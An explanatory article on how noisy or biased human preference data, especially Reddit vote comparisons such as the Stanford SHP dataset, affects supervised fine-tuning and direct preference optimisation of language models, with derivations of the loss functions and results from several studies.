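# How low-quality human preference data affects fine-tuning

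## What preference data is and what two training methods learn from it

Preference data records which of two answers to the same question somebody liked better. Companies and researchers use it late in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to steer a model that already writes fluent text towards answers people find useful and safe. The judgements come from paid crowdworkers, from chatbot users who click on one of two replies, from forum members voting on comments, and sometimes from another language model. Many of these judgements are careless, and some measure something other than what the developer intended. The damage depends on what is wrong with the data and on the training method. Most experiments on this question use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or direct preference optimisation (DPO).

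Preference data consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers. Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" One answer reads "Blot it, then soak it in cold water with a little wool detergent." The other reads "Put it through a hot wash with bleach." An annotator picks the first, which is recorded as the chosen answer, and the second is recorded as the rejected answer. The record usually doesn't include the reason for the choice.

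*Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training from human feedback gives two reasons for collecting such comparisons. Many questions have no right answer, such as which of two poems is better, and people can tell which of two answers is better before they are able to write one as good. The interface limits which judgments annotators can record. An early interface for Anthropic's Claude models offered eight grades and no tie, so annotators had to choose one answer even when the two were equally good, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena allowed ties. Almost everyone then trains only on the labels "chosen" and "rejected" and ignores the grades.

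Developers usually first pretrain a model on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). SFT then trains the model to reproduce good answers to a set of prompts. Those answers can come from a separate collection or from the chosen halves of the preference pairs. DPO comes last and uses both halves. An older alternative to DPO, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model on the pairs and then optimises the language model against its scores, usually with the PPO algorithm. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this older method holds four models in memory at once and DPO holds two, which partly explains DPO's popularity in open research.

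### The two loss functions

A loss function is a number that training tries to make small. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen answer (the "winner") and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the "loser"). The model has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$: the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in $y$, each given the tokens before it. For one pair, SFT on the chosen answer has the loss

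$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable, and that is all there is to it.

DPO needs a theory of what a preference is. It borrows one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. In the Bradley-Terry model every answer has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends on the gap between their two scores, $r_w$ and $r_l$:

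$$\Pr(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so two excellent answers get the same prediction as two terrible ones if the gap is the same.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, starts from the goal of the older route: find a model whose answers score highly on average without straying far from a frozen starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of straying. This problem has an exact solution,

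$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible answer. But solving the equation for the score gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big],$$

and the awkward term depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. With the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, the loss for one pair is

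$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l).$$

Here $\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since training began, and $\Delta_l$ is the same change for the rejected answer. The margin $m$ measures how far training has shifted the model from the rejected answer towards the chosen one.

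### What one step of DPO does

Training changes $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the negative of the gradient. By the chain rule the gradient has two factors. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out of the derivative of $m$, which leaves $\beta\,[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)]$. Multiplied together:

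$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The bracket pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, so a wrong label reverses the direction. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales this push and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. When training begins, the model and the reference model are the same, so $m = 0$ and the factor is one half for every pair. Pairs therefore start with the same weight even if the model already favours the blotting answer a thousand to one, because DPO measures only change since the start of training.

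The reference model is usually the model that came out of SFT. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) puts common values of $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. A small $\beta$ lets each label, right or wrong, move the model far from the reference model. For the weight on a pair to drop from 0.5 to 0.1, the margin has to reach about 2.2. At $\beta = 0.5$, that happens once the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown 81-fold. At $\beta = 0.1$, they have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold, which for answers of a hundred tokens each amounts to a change of roughly 11% in the probability of each token.

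### Absolute and relative quality

The loss for SFT on the chosen answer doesn't include the rejected answer, so replacing the bleach advice with a brilliant answer or with gibberish wouldn't change the training. The model learns to write like the chosen answer, including its spelling mistakes, so the result depends on how good that answer is in absolute terms.

DPO depends on the contrast, meaning the ways in which the two answers differ. If they are identical, the bracket in the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair, however good the text. Pan and colleagues derive the general version. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions from which a dataset's chosen and rejected answers come, and suppose the two answers in a pair are independent draws. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

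$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

An answer that is equally common among chosen and rejected responses has a ratio of one. DPO keeps the relative likelihoods of such answers the same as in the reference model.

The two methods can have different effects when both answers in a pair are bad. In the jumper example, suppose the chosen answer is "Rub the stain hard with warm water" and the rejected one is the hot wash with bleach. The label is correct, since rubbing does less harm. SFT makes the advice to rub more probable, so a model that would have said "blot it" gets worse. DPO also makes the rubbing answer more probable relative to the bleach answer, but it learns from the difference between them. The model may learn to prefer milder treatments in general, and so recommend blotting, or it may learn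 only to recommend rubbing, and the pair doesn't determine which.

In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can improve by learning which of two wrong answers is less wrong. They used tasks where wrongness comes in degrees. For example, if the shortest route through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than an answer of 11. They discarded every correct answer, paired the wrong ones, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs at a time. Up to 7.0% of answers became correct, and the remaining wrong answers became up to 9.0% less wrong. These tasks suit the method unusually well because a less wrong answer is closer to the correct one, which is often not the case in ordinary chat data.

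Pan and colleagues' own experiments seem at first to contradict this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on versions of UltraFeedback, a large open preference dataset, and scored it on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares its answers with a baseline's. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers was held constant. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The absolute quality of the chosen answers therefore mattered more than the gap, even though the method's loss contains only a difference between chosen and rejected answers.

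The absolute quality of the chosen answers can matter a great deal to DPO, but it acts through the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. If the rejected answers resemble what the model already writes, that contrast is also the difference between the chosen answers and the model's current behaviour, so learning it moves the model towards the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues prove a version of this. When the rejected answers come from the model itself during training and $\beta$ is small, the DPO gradient is approximately that of SFT on the chosen answers, plus a pull back towards the reference model. On UltraFeedback the two procedures ended up close, at 37.6 and 35.8 points.

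The DPO loss also rewards widening the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, which can happen while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. *From r to Q* (2024) attributes this to the usual practice of running SFT before DPO. If SFT worked perfectly, the reference model would produce exactly the distribution of chosen answers. No other model would give those answers a higher average log-probability, so any change to the distribution would lower it. In the paper's experiments, both answers lost probability under DPO when SFT came first, but their probabilities showed little trend when it did not.

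The probability that a response loses during training moves to other responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models to favour "No" over "Never" as a reply. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from nearly all answers to the one that was already most likely.

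### Five faults behind the words "low quality"

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found no rigorous method for comparing preference datasets, although people in the field have long assumed that careful curation makes them better. It proposed its own measures, including how well a dataset withstands added noise. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the problems into noise, pairs whose two responses are hard to tell apart, and annotators with different preferences. A finer division into five faults is more useful for comparing SFT with DPO, because the faults affect the two methods differently.

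Some pairs have a label that contradicts the judgement the dataset is meant to record, which is called label noise. For example, an annotator might misclick and mark the bleach advice as the chosen answer. SFT then trains the model to copy that advice, and DPO moves the model away from blotting. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked five open DPO datasets against an independent reward model. In four of them, the reward model's preference matched the label in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The remaining labels aren't necessarily wrong, because reward models also make errors and some of the answers were nearly identical. Agreement was higher in the fifth dataset, which contains only computer code, perhaps because syntax errors are hard to overlook.

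Near-identical answers are a separate problem. A pair like "Blot it, then rinse" and "Dab it, then rinse" does SFT no harm, since either answer is worth copying. But it can harm DPO, because probability shifts most easily to responses outside the pair when the two answers are similar. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, the share it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose answers had the most similar internal representations in the model prevented this drop.

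A pair of two bad answers hurts SFT directly, and DPO can learn from it only if one answer is clearly less bad. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) builds this condition into a modified loss. The method estimates during training whether each pair is clean, flipped or a tie (two answers that are similarly good, similarly bad or barely different), and the loss discourages a large margin on ties.

A label can also accurately record something other than what the developer wanted to measure. A developer may want good laundry advice, but the most popular forum reply to the jumper question may well be "Switch to white wine." Votes measure popularity, so collecting more of them would only confirm the result. SFT trains the model to copy such jokes, while DPO strengthens whatever sets the popular answers apart from the unpopular ones. Paid annotation has a milder form of the same problem. Lambert lists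 what a single preference score combines, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the interface. Cho and colleagues name length and confident wording as cues that influence labels.

The last fault is missing coverage, which inspecting individual pairs cannot reveal. A million flawless pairs about laundry contain no example of refusing to help with a crime. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if the answer never occurs in the data. This does not strictly hold for a real network, where all answers share the same parameters and changing the probability of one can change another's, as happened to "Yes" in the experiment with "No" and "Never". But the labels in the data do not control the direction of this side effect.

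### How experiments measure safety and reasoning

The most common measure of safety is the refusal rate, the share of prompts that a model refuses to answer. Razin and colleagues measured it on SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, where a higher rate is better. On harmless prompts a lower rate is better, and researchers include some that only sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a frozen program?" Researchers need to report the two rates separately, because a model that refuses every prompt would get a perfect score on the unsafe ones but be useless. In other experiments, researchers run a classifier over the model's answers to get a toxicity score, which estimates how insulting or hateful the text is. This is a narrower measure of safety, because polite instructions for making a poison would get a low toxicity score.

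Reasoning tests use questions with known answers, so a program can mark the responses without relying on anyone's taste. Djuhera and colleagues used GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH (competition problems), BBH (a mixed set of hard tasks, many of them logic puzzles) and MuSR (deductions from short stories, such as who committed a murder). The tests leave very different amounts of room for improvement. One Llama-3.1-8B model scored 76.2% on GSM8K and 12.1% on MATH after SFT and before any DPO.

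## Reddit comparisons: how votes become training labels

Years of forum votes offer a free alternative to hiring people to compare answers. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used such votes to build 5.8 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 1.1 million from Reddit, a forum whose members vote comments up or down. A forum comparison is a preference pair inferred from the votes on two comments under the same post.

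Each StackExchange answer received a score of $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded to the nearest whole number, plus one point if the asker had accepted it. Unaccepted answers with 12 and 20 upvotes both score 4, so neither is labeled as better. The Reddit comparisons used only upvotes and ignored when the comments were written.

Askell and colleagues used these pairs to pretrain a reward model rather than to train a chatbot directly. They then trained the reward model further on a smaller set of purpose-made comparisons. The pretraining reduced the number of purpose-made comparisons the model needed, but it helped more when the model learned only to tell good answers from bad ones than when it learned the full ranking by votes. They suggest this is because a ranking learned from votes may have to be unlearned later. SFT or DPO on forum comparisons alone has no later stage in which that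 could happen.

### Building the Stanford dataset

The best-known public collection of forum comparisons is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky at Stanford published in 2023. It contains 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums.

The first step in building the dataset was to choose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where posts usually ask a question, readers value answers for being helpful, and answers need some objective basis. Askscience met the last criterion, but AskAmericans did not. The pairs are spread unevenly across topics. Cooking and baking supply a quarter of them, engineering a sixth, and the medical forum askdocs 2%.

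Next they collected posts, starting with the top 1,000 in each subreddit because Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more. They searched for 25 posts similar to each of these, which gave up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. They kept unedited text posts from before 2023 that had a score of at least 10 and no adult content. A Reddit score is one plus the upvotes minus the downvotes. They dropped comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who had asked the question, along with any comment that scored below 2. They also took at most 50 comments from each post, which can still form 1,225 pairs, so that a few very busy threads wouldn't dominate the data.

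In the last step, the Stanford group keep a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. Early comments tend to score higher simply because more people see them. The later comment had less time to collect votes, so a head start cannot explain its lead. If the earlier comment is ahead, its lead could come from quality or from exposure, so they discard the pair. ELI5, an older Reddit dataset, records only comments and scores, and the group argue that scores alone cannot reveal a preference.

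The first formal selection rule in the dataset's documentation mistakenly requires the preferred comment to have been written "no later than" the other one, when it should be no earlier. The explanation on the same page gives the correct order. The data also confirm it, because the field that counts the seconds from the rejected comment to the chosen one is never negative.

### One pair, from votes to label

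The documentation includes an example from the cooking forum askculinary. DagsHub, a site for sharing datasets, reproduces it with its scores and times. In November 2021, someone with ten pounds of raspberries asked how to take them apart "down to the individual seeds" because tweezers were too slow. One commenter suggested Pectinex, an enzyme cooks use to separate citrus segments, and wondered whether a shorter soak would work on raspberries. The other said raspberry stains fade within weeks and hoped "she" would get nice photos of the stains on her dress.

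The enzyme comment scored 340 and the stain comment 166, so both meet the minimum score of 2. The enzyme comment was posted two seconds after the stain comment and has the higher score, so the pair qualifies. The dataset records the enzyme comment as preferred, along with the score ratio, 2.05.

The label is sensible, because only the enzyme comment addresses the question. The post doesn't mention a dress, yet the stain comment collected 166 points, presumably from readers who enjoyed it or knew some context that the record lacks. The timestamp rule was barely needed here, since the comments were posted two seconds apart. If the scores had been reversed, the rule would have removed the pair, although two seconds of extra exposure could hardly explain a 174-point lead.

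DPO ignores the difference in score between two comments, so a pair scored 3 and 2, where a single vote decided the label, starts with the same weight as a pair with a much wider margin.

The rule also ties the label to the order in which comments were written. The first comment under a post is the earlier one in every pair, so it can only be a rejected answer, however good it is, unless another comment appeared in the same second. Likewise, the last comment can only be a chosen answer. A model trained on these pairs might therefore learn whatever distinguishes late comments from early ones, such as more time spent on research or remarks about what others have already suggested.

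### What the label records

The timestamp rule addresses exposure but not the influence of votes on later votes. Reddit shows comment scores publicly, and a high score attracts more upvotes, a herding effect for which the Stanford group cite a 2013 study by Muchnik and colleagues. Two equally good comments can end up with very different scores if one happens to get the first few votes. The 340 and 166 points in the raspberry thread are therefore weaker evidence than some 500 independent judgements would be. The group warn that models trained on SHP may not generalise to settings where people vote without seeing the score.

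With herding, unlike a misclick, the label correctly records which comment scored higher, but that comment may not be more helpful or more accurate. Most comments cite no source, and voters often can't check a claim about tax law or bread. The subreddit askhistorians is an exception because its moderators expect citations, but it supplies less than 1% of the pairs. The votes also come from an unrepresentative group, since Reddit's users are disproportionately male and mostly from rich, Western, English-speaking countries.

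Toxic material is scarce in SHP because the Stanford group picked well-moderated subreddits, excluded adult posts and set a minimum score. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes never appears in the data, even as a rejected answer. DPO training on SHP therefore has few abusive or dangerous answers to push the model away from. The group says SHP is not meant for reducing harm and recommends part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) for that purpose.

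On less moderated forums, votes can reward offensive comments. In *LLMs Cannot (Yet) Match the Specificity and Simplicity of Online Finance Communities*, Kahl, Buz and colleagues (2024) built 61,610 comparisons from 15 subreddits that discuss money. The comment labelled better had to score at least 10 points more than the other, which could score at most 3. They used no timestamp rule, so a low score may only mean that few people saw the comment. A classifier for offensive language flagged 5.4% of the higher-scoring comments, which they removed. The share was 3% in personalfinance but 36% in wallstreetbets, a forum known for reckless trades and crude jokes. Such classifiers can mistake swearing for abuse, so the true share may be lower.

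### Why refusal and reasoning are hard to learn from votes

Forum comments contain few refusals because members who don't want to help usually post nothing, whereas a chatbot has to reply to every message, even if only to decline. Moderators also delete many of the requests that a chatbot should refuse. SHP therefore lacks coverage of both harmful prompts and refusals.

If the data contains no refusals, DPO can change a model's refusal rate only as a side effect of other changes. SFT on the chosen comments may do more damage, because every example shows somebody answering the question and none reinforces the model's earlier training to decline some requests.

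The closest thing to a refusal in SHP is probably a reply that responds to a legitimate question by advising the person to see a doctor or a lawyer. A model could learn the wrong behavior from votes on these replies. If voters tend to prefer a confident diagnosis, DPO makes the cautious reply less likely.

Reddit comparisons teach reasoning poorly for a different reason. A good pair for teaching reasoning would contain two attempts at the same problem that diverge at one step, so that the contrast isolates the error. Two Reddit comments come from different people and differ in approach, tone, length and opinion. The label covers the whole comment, so a clear explanation with a mistake can beat a correct one that is hard to follow. The subject matter doesn't help much either, since askphysics and askscience together supply 6% of SHP, and many of the cooking questions need experience more than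 a chain of deductions.

StackExchange votes offer a somewhat better signal. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a successor with more than a million pairs, adds dozens of StackExchange sites, including mathematics, physics and programming. It applies the same timestamp rule but also keeps StackExchange answers with negative scores. StackExchange users are more likely to vote an answer down for being wrong than for being abusive, so the rejected answers can include plain errors, though the label doesn't show where the error is.

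### How well a model can predict the votes

The Stanford group trained FLAN-T5-xl, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to pick the winning comment, and it was right on 72 to 73% of unseen pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so the votes aren't entirely random. A miss doesn't necessarily mean the label is wrong, because the model also makes mistakes and some outcomes depend on things outside the text, such as who voted first.

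A larger model might not help much. The group also released two reward models, both called SteamSHP, trained on SHP and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The version with 3 billion parameters reached 72.8% accuracy, less than one point above the 72.0% reached by the version with 780 million. Two sizes are too few to establish a ceiling, but the gain was small for nearly four times as many parameters. All these figures exclude examples longer than 512 tokens, so they don't cover the most detailed exchanges.

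Accuracy ranged from 65% to 80% across subreddits. A model trained on one subreddit, such as the cooking forum, also predicted votes poorly in an unrelated one, such as a forum about cars. Part of what it learned was therefore specific to one subreddit, such as the community's tastes or facts about its subject. A model trained on a mix of 18 subreddits learns an average of their standards, weighted towards the largest subreddits.

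The group got better results on the askculinary data by training on fewer pairs. They kept only pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, and used no more than five pairs from each post. The resulting model was more accurate on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5, with "no real downsides" above it. Leaving out pairs with close scores during training therefore improved predictions even for such pairs, which suggests that many of their labels were close to chance. But some of the gain may come from the limit of five pairs per post. The same comment can appear in dozens of pairs, which makes it easy for a model to memorise, and the limit reduces that risk.

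A ratio is also a crude measure of certainty. Scores of 4 and 2 pass the filter just as 340 and 166 do, although a few more votes could have reversed the first result.

### What Reddit voters prefer

Accuracy figures show that votes follow a pattern, but not what the pattern is. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, introduces a method for identifying it. The method finds traits in the data, whereas earlier work tested traits that researchers had thought of in advance, such as length or politeness.

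Movva and colleagues start by converting each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a list that represents how the two differ, but people can't interpret it. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild these differences from a few reusable features. They allow 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active in an average pair. With so few available, each feature has to represent a difference that recurs across many pairs.

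A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the answers differ, such as in their use of slang. To check the description, another model marks which answer fits it better in each of 300 further pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values.

None of this uses the preference labels. The features show what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the differences between answers on which a dataset could in principle reveal a preference. If both answers in every pair are polite, the dataset can't show whether people like politeness, and a dataset without refusals can't show what people think of them. In DPO terms, measurable preferences describe the contrast between the two answers in a pair.

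Expressed preferences are the measurable differences that predict which answer won. For each feature $j$, the researchers fit the equation

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell),$$

where $z_j$ measures how much more strongly answer A shows the feature than answer B, and $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ come from the data. Including $\ell$ matters because people often prefer longer answers, and a feature might otherwise look popular only because it goes with length. The researchers then convert $\beta_j$ into a change in win rate. A change of 10 points means roughly that answers with the feature win 55% of their comparisons and their rivals win 45%.

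For Reddit they used SHP, and these were among the preferences they found:

| What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with this difference |
|---|---|---|
| Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 | 18% |
| Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Replies with a witty one-liner instead of advice | +3 | 11% |

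A StackExchange pair in SHP-2 is an example of the first row. A researcher asked how to respond when someone asks whether he anonymously reviewed their paper. One reply said he could answer truthfully if he wished. A later reply told the story of a physicist who reviewed a paper by Einstein and never admitted it. The later reply scored higher, 5 points to 2.

None of the four effects is large, and a developer wouldn't object to some of them. For example, a story about the writer's failed loaf can be exactly what a baker needs. The preference for unqualified answers is more worrying, because it rewards certainty whether or not the writer has grounds for it. DPO would strengthen a model's tendency to sound certain along with any real helpfulness.

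Reddit's voters have different tastes from the people who rated answers for other datasets. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF, where paid crowdworkers compared a chatbot's replies. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested subjects such as abortion and religion, the strongest effect is a dislike of informal language. Reddit's voters also favour answers that are critical and stress what could go wrong, which could make a model less likely to flatter users. Annotators in another dataset, Community Alignment, tend to reject such answers. Developers often mix several preference datasets, and Movva and colleagues point out that opposing preferences may then cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

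The method finds only correlations, so slang may be linked to votes only because experienced members use more of it, though a model can still learn the slang. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the table doesn't show whether Reddit's voters recognise a correct solution. The features also miss part of the pattern in the labels. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they predicted labels with an average score of 0.67 across seven datasets, while an ordinary reward model reached 0.77.

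### Why developers use forum data anyway

Forum comparisons cost little to collect, and the questions come from people who wanted an answer. People also wrote the answers, whereas in HH-RLHF a language model wrote both replies, so the better one was limited by what that model could produce. SHP's posts all date from before 2023, when few people used chatbots to write comments. Although the votes influence each other, a popular thread still combines the judgments of hundreds of readers, while a typical paid label comes from a single crowdworker.

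These strengths can show up in a trained model. Kahl and colleagues used their filtered finance data to train several 7-billion-parameter models with SFT and then DPO. They report that the models gave simpler and more specific answers after training, even those that developers had already tuned as assistants. This change is expected from imitating forum members, who tend to address one person's situation in plain words. New data of this kind has become harder to get because Reddit restricted access in mid-2023.

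Researchers still use the old data. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, asked whether a small language model could label SHP pairs more usefully than the votes themselves. They took four subreddits, on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy. A model with 0.5 billion parameters learned from the vote labels on 30% of the pairs and then assigned its own labels to the other 70%. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters trained on that 70% with DPO, and the researchers multiplied the loss for each pair by the small model's confidence,

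$$C = 2\,\big[\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.5\big],$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores it gave the two comments. The weight is zero when the small model can't tell them apart and approaches one when it is sure. For comparison, they also trained the larger models on the same pairs with the original vote labels.

A reward model compared answers written after DPO with answers written by the same model after SFT only. A 50% win rate for the DPO answers would mean that DPO had brought no improvement. Training on the vote labels gave an average win rate of 53.9%, but only 49.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model on baking. The small model's labels gave 55.8% without the confidence weights and 56.6% with them. Its labels probably did better because it had learned which answers usually win, so they differed from the votes in some cases where the vote result was due to chance. The weights also reduce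 the influence of close contests, much as the Stanford group did by filtering on the score ratio.

The reward model that judged the answers, the smaller SteamSHP, was itself trained on SHP. A higher percentage therefore means that the answers fit Reddit's votes better, not that they are more accurate or safer. The comparison is also uneven because each model's SFT stage used the answers its own labels marked as chosen, which gave the models different starting points. A reward model trained on these votes should favour models trained on the same votes, yet DPO on the vote labels barely beat SFT. The votes may not be the only cause, because Afzali and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, a fairly high value that keeps a model closer to its starting point whatever the quality of the labels.

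## One model trained on fourteen preference datasets

Finding out whether forum votes make a model safer or better at reasoning requires tests unrelated to the votes and a comparison in which only the data changes. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison by using DPO to train a separate copy of one model, TÜLU 2 13B, on each of 14 preference datasets and giving every copy the same 11 tests.

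TÜLU 2 13B is a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 that had already gone through SFT on a broad mix of instructions. Llama 2 came out in 2023, and much stronger models of that size exist now, so the changes in TÜLU 2 13B's scores are more interesting than the scores themselves.

Two of the datasets, SHP-2 and a set of StackExchange pairs, come from the web. People labelled six others, including HH-RLHF and HelpSteer. HelpSteer's annotators rated each answer separately for qualities such as correctness and coherence. AI models labelled the remaining six, including UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. Three collections appear twice: Chatbot Arena in an earlier and a later release, AlpacaFarm with human labels and with GPT-4 labels, and UltraFeedback with labels computed in two ways.

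The tests fall into six categories:

- Factuality: MMLU, a set of exam questions.
- Reasoning: GSM8K and BBH.
- Coding: HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short programming problems. A problem counts as solved if one of ten attempts works.
- Truthfulness: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions.
- Safety: ToxiGen, which measures how often a model writes hateful text, and XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous.
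- Instruction following: two versions of AlpacaEval, plus IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit.

The overall average is the mean of the six category scores, so TruthfulQA alone counts as much as the three instruction-following tests together. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Trained on | Pairs | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instructions | Average |
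|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (starting model) | – | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 47.7 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 46.8 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall rating | 60,908 | 48.8 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
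| UltraFeedback, separate ratings averaged | 60,908 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The average includes factuality, which the table leaves out because it stayed within a point of the starting score of 55.4 in every row.

### A flat average can hide large changes

Training on half a million forum comparisons from SHP-2 moved the average score only from 56.8 to 56.9, because larger changes in individual categories mostly offset each other. Coding fell by 4.8 points and safety by 1.4, while truthfulness rose by 5.6 and instruction following by 1.4. Reasoning and factuality barely changed. The average absolute change across the six categories was 2.2 points.

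The model trained on PRM800K had the same average score as the one trained on SHP-2, 56.9, but different strengths. PRM800K consists of solutions to maths problems in which people marked individual steps as right or wrong. Training on its 6,949 pairs raised reasoning by 1.9 points and coding by 1.5, and lowered truthfulness by 1.9. A developer who wants a programming assistant would therefore prefer PRM800K, while one who cares most about avoiding misconceptions would prefer SHP-2.

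Gains and losses can also cancel out within a category. XSTest combines unsafe and harmless prompts in one score, so a model that refuses more of both can score the same as before.

It is hard to say how far to trust the smaller changes, because Ivison and colleagues give one score per dataset, with no error bars or repeated runs. Their only significance test is for a comparison of training methods. A change of 0.1 in the average or reasoning score is therefore not evidence of an effect in either direction. The drop in coding after training on SHP-2 is more credible, because StackExchange, the other web dataset, produced a similar drop of 5.5 points. Even so, HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, and a score based on ten attempts also depends on how varied the attempts are. DPO may have lowered the score by making the attempts more alike, without making the model much worse at programming.

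In *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024) ran smaller-scale experiments, each with five random seeds. They also varied the starting model, which Ivison and colleagues kept fixed. They trained two versions of Mistral-7B on harmlessness pairs from one of their datasets, BeaverTails, a collection of answers with safety labels. They then scored the models' answers to prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, with a higher score meaning less toxicity. Both versions started at 1.3. The version that had already learned to follow instructions rose to 3.5, while the one fresh from pretraining fell to -3.7. The 14 results for TÜLU 2 come from a model that already followed instructions, so they may not hold for one that doesn't.

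### Why most of the effects were small

The starting model's safety score was already 91.8. That score is the mean of two tests, and the model scored 85.3 on XSTest, so it must have scored about 98 on ToxiGen. A perfect ToxiGen result would have raised the safety score by less than one point. This is a ceiling effect, in which a model that already passes nearly all of a test can't improve its score much. HH-RLHF contains many pairs about harmful requests and added only 1.3 points, but the same pairs might have added far more to a model that started at 50.

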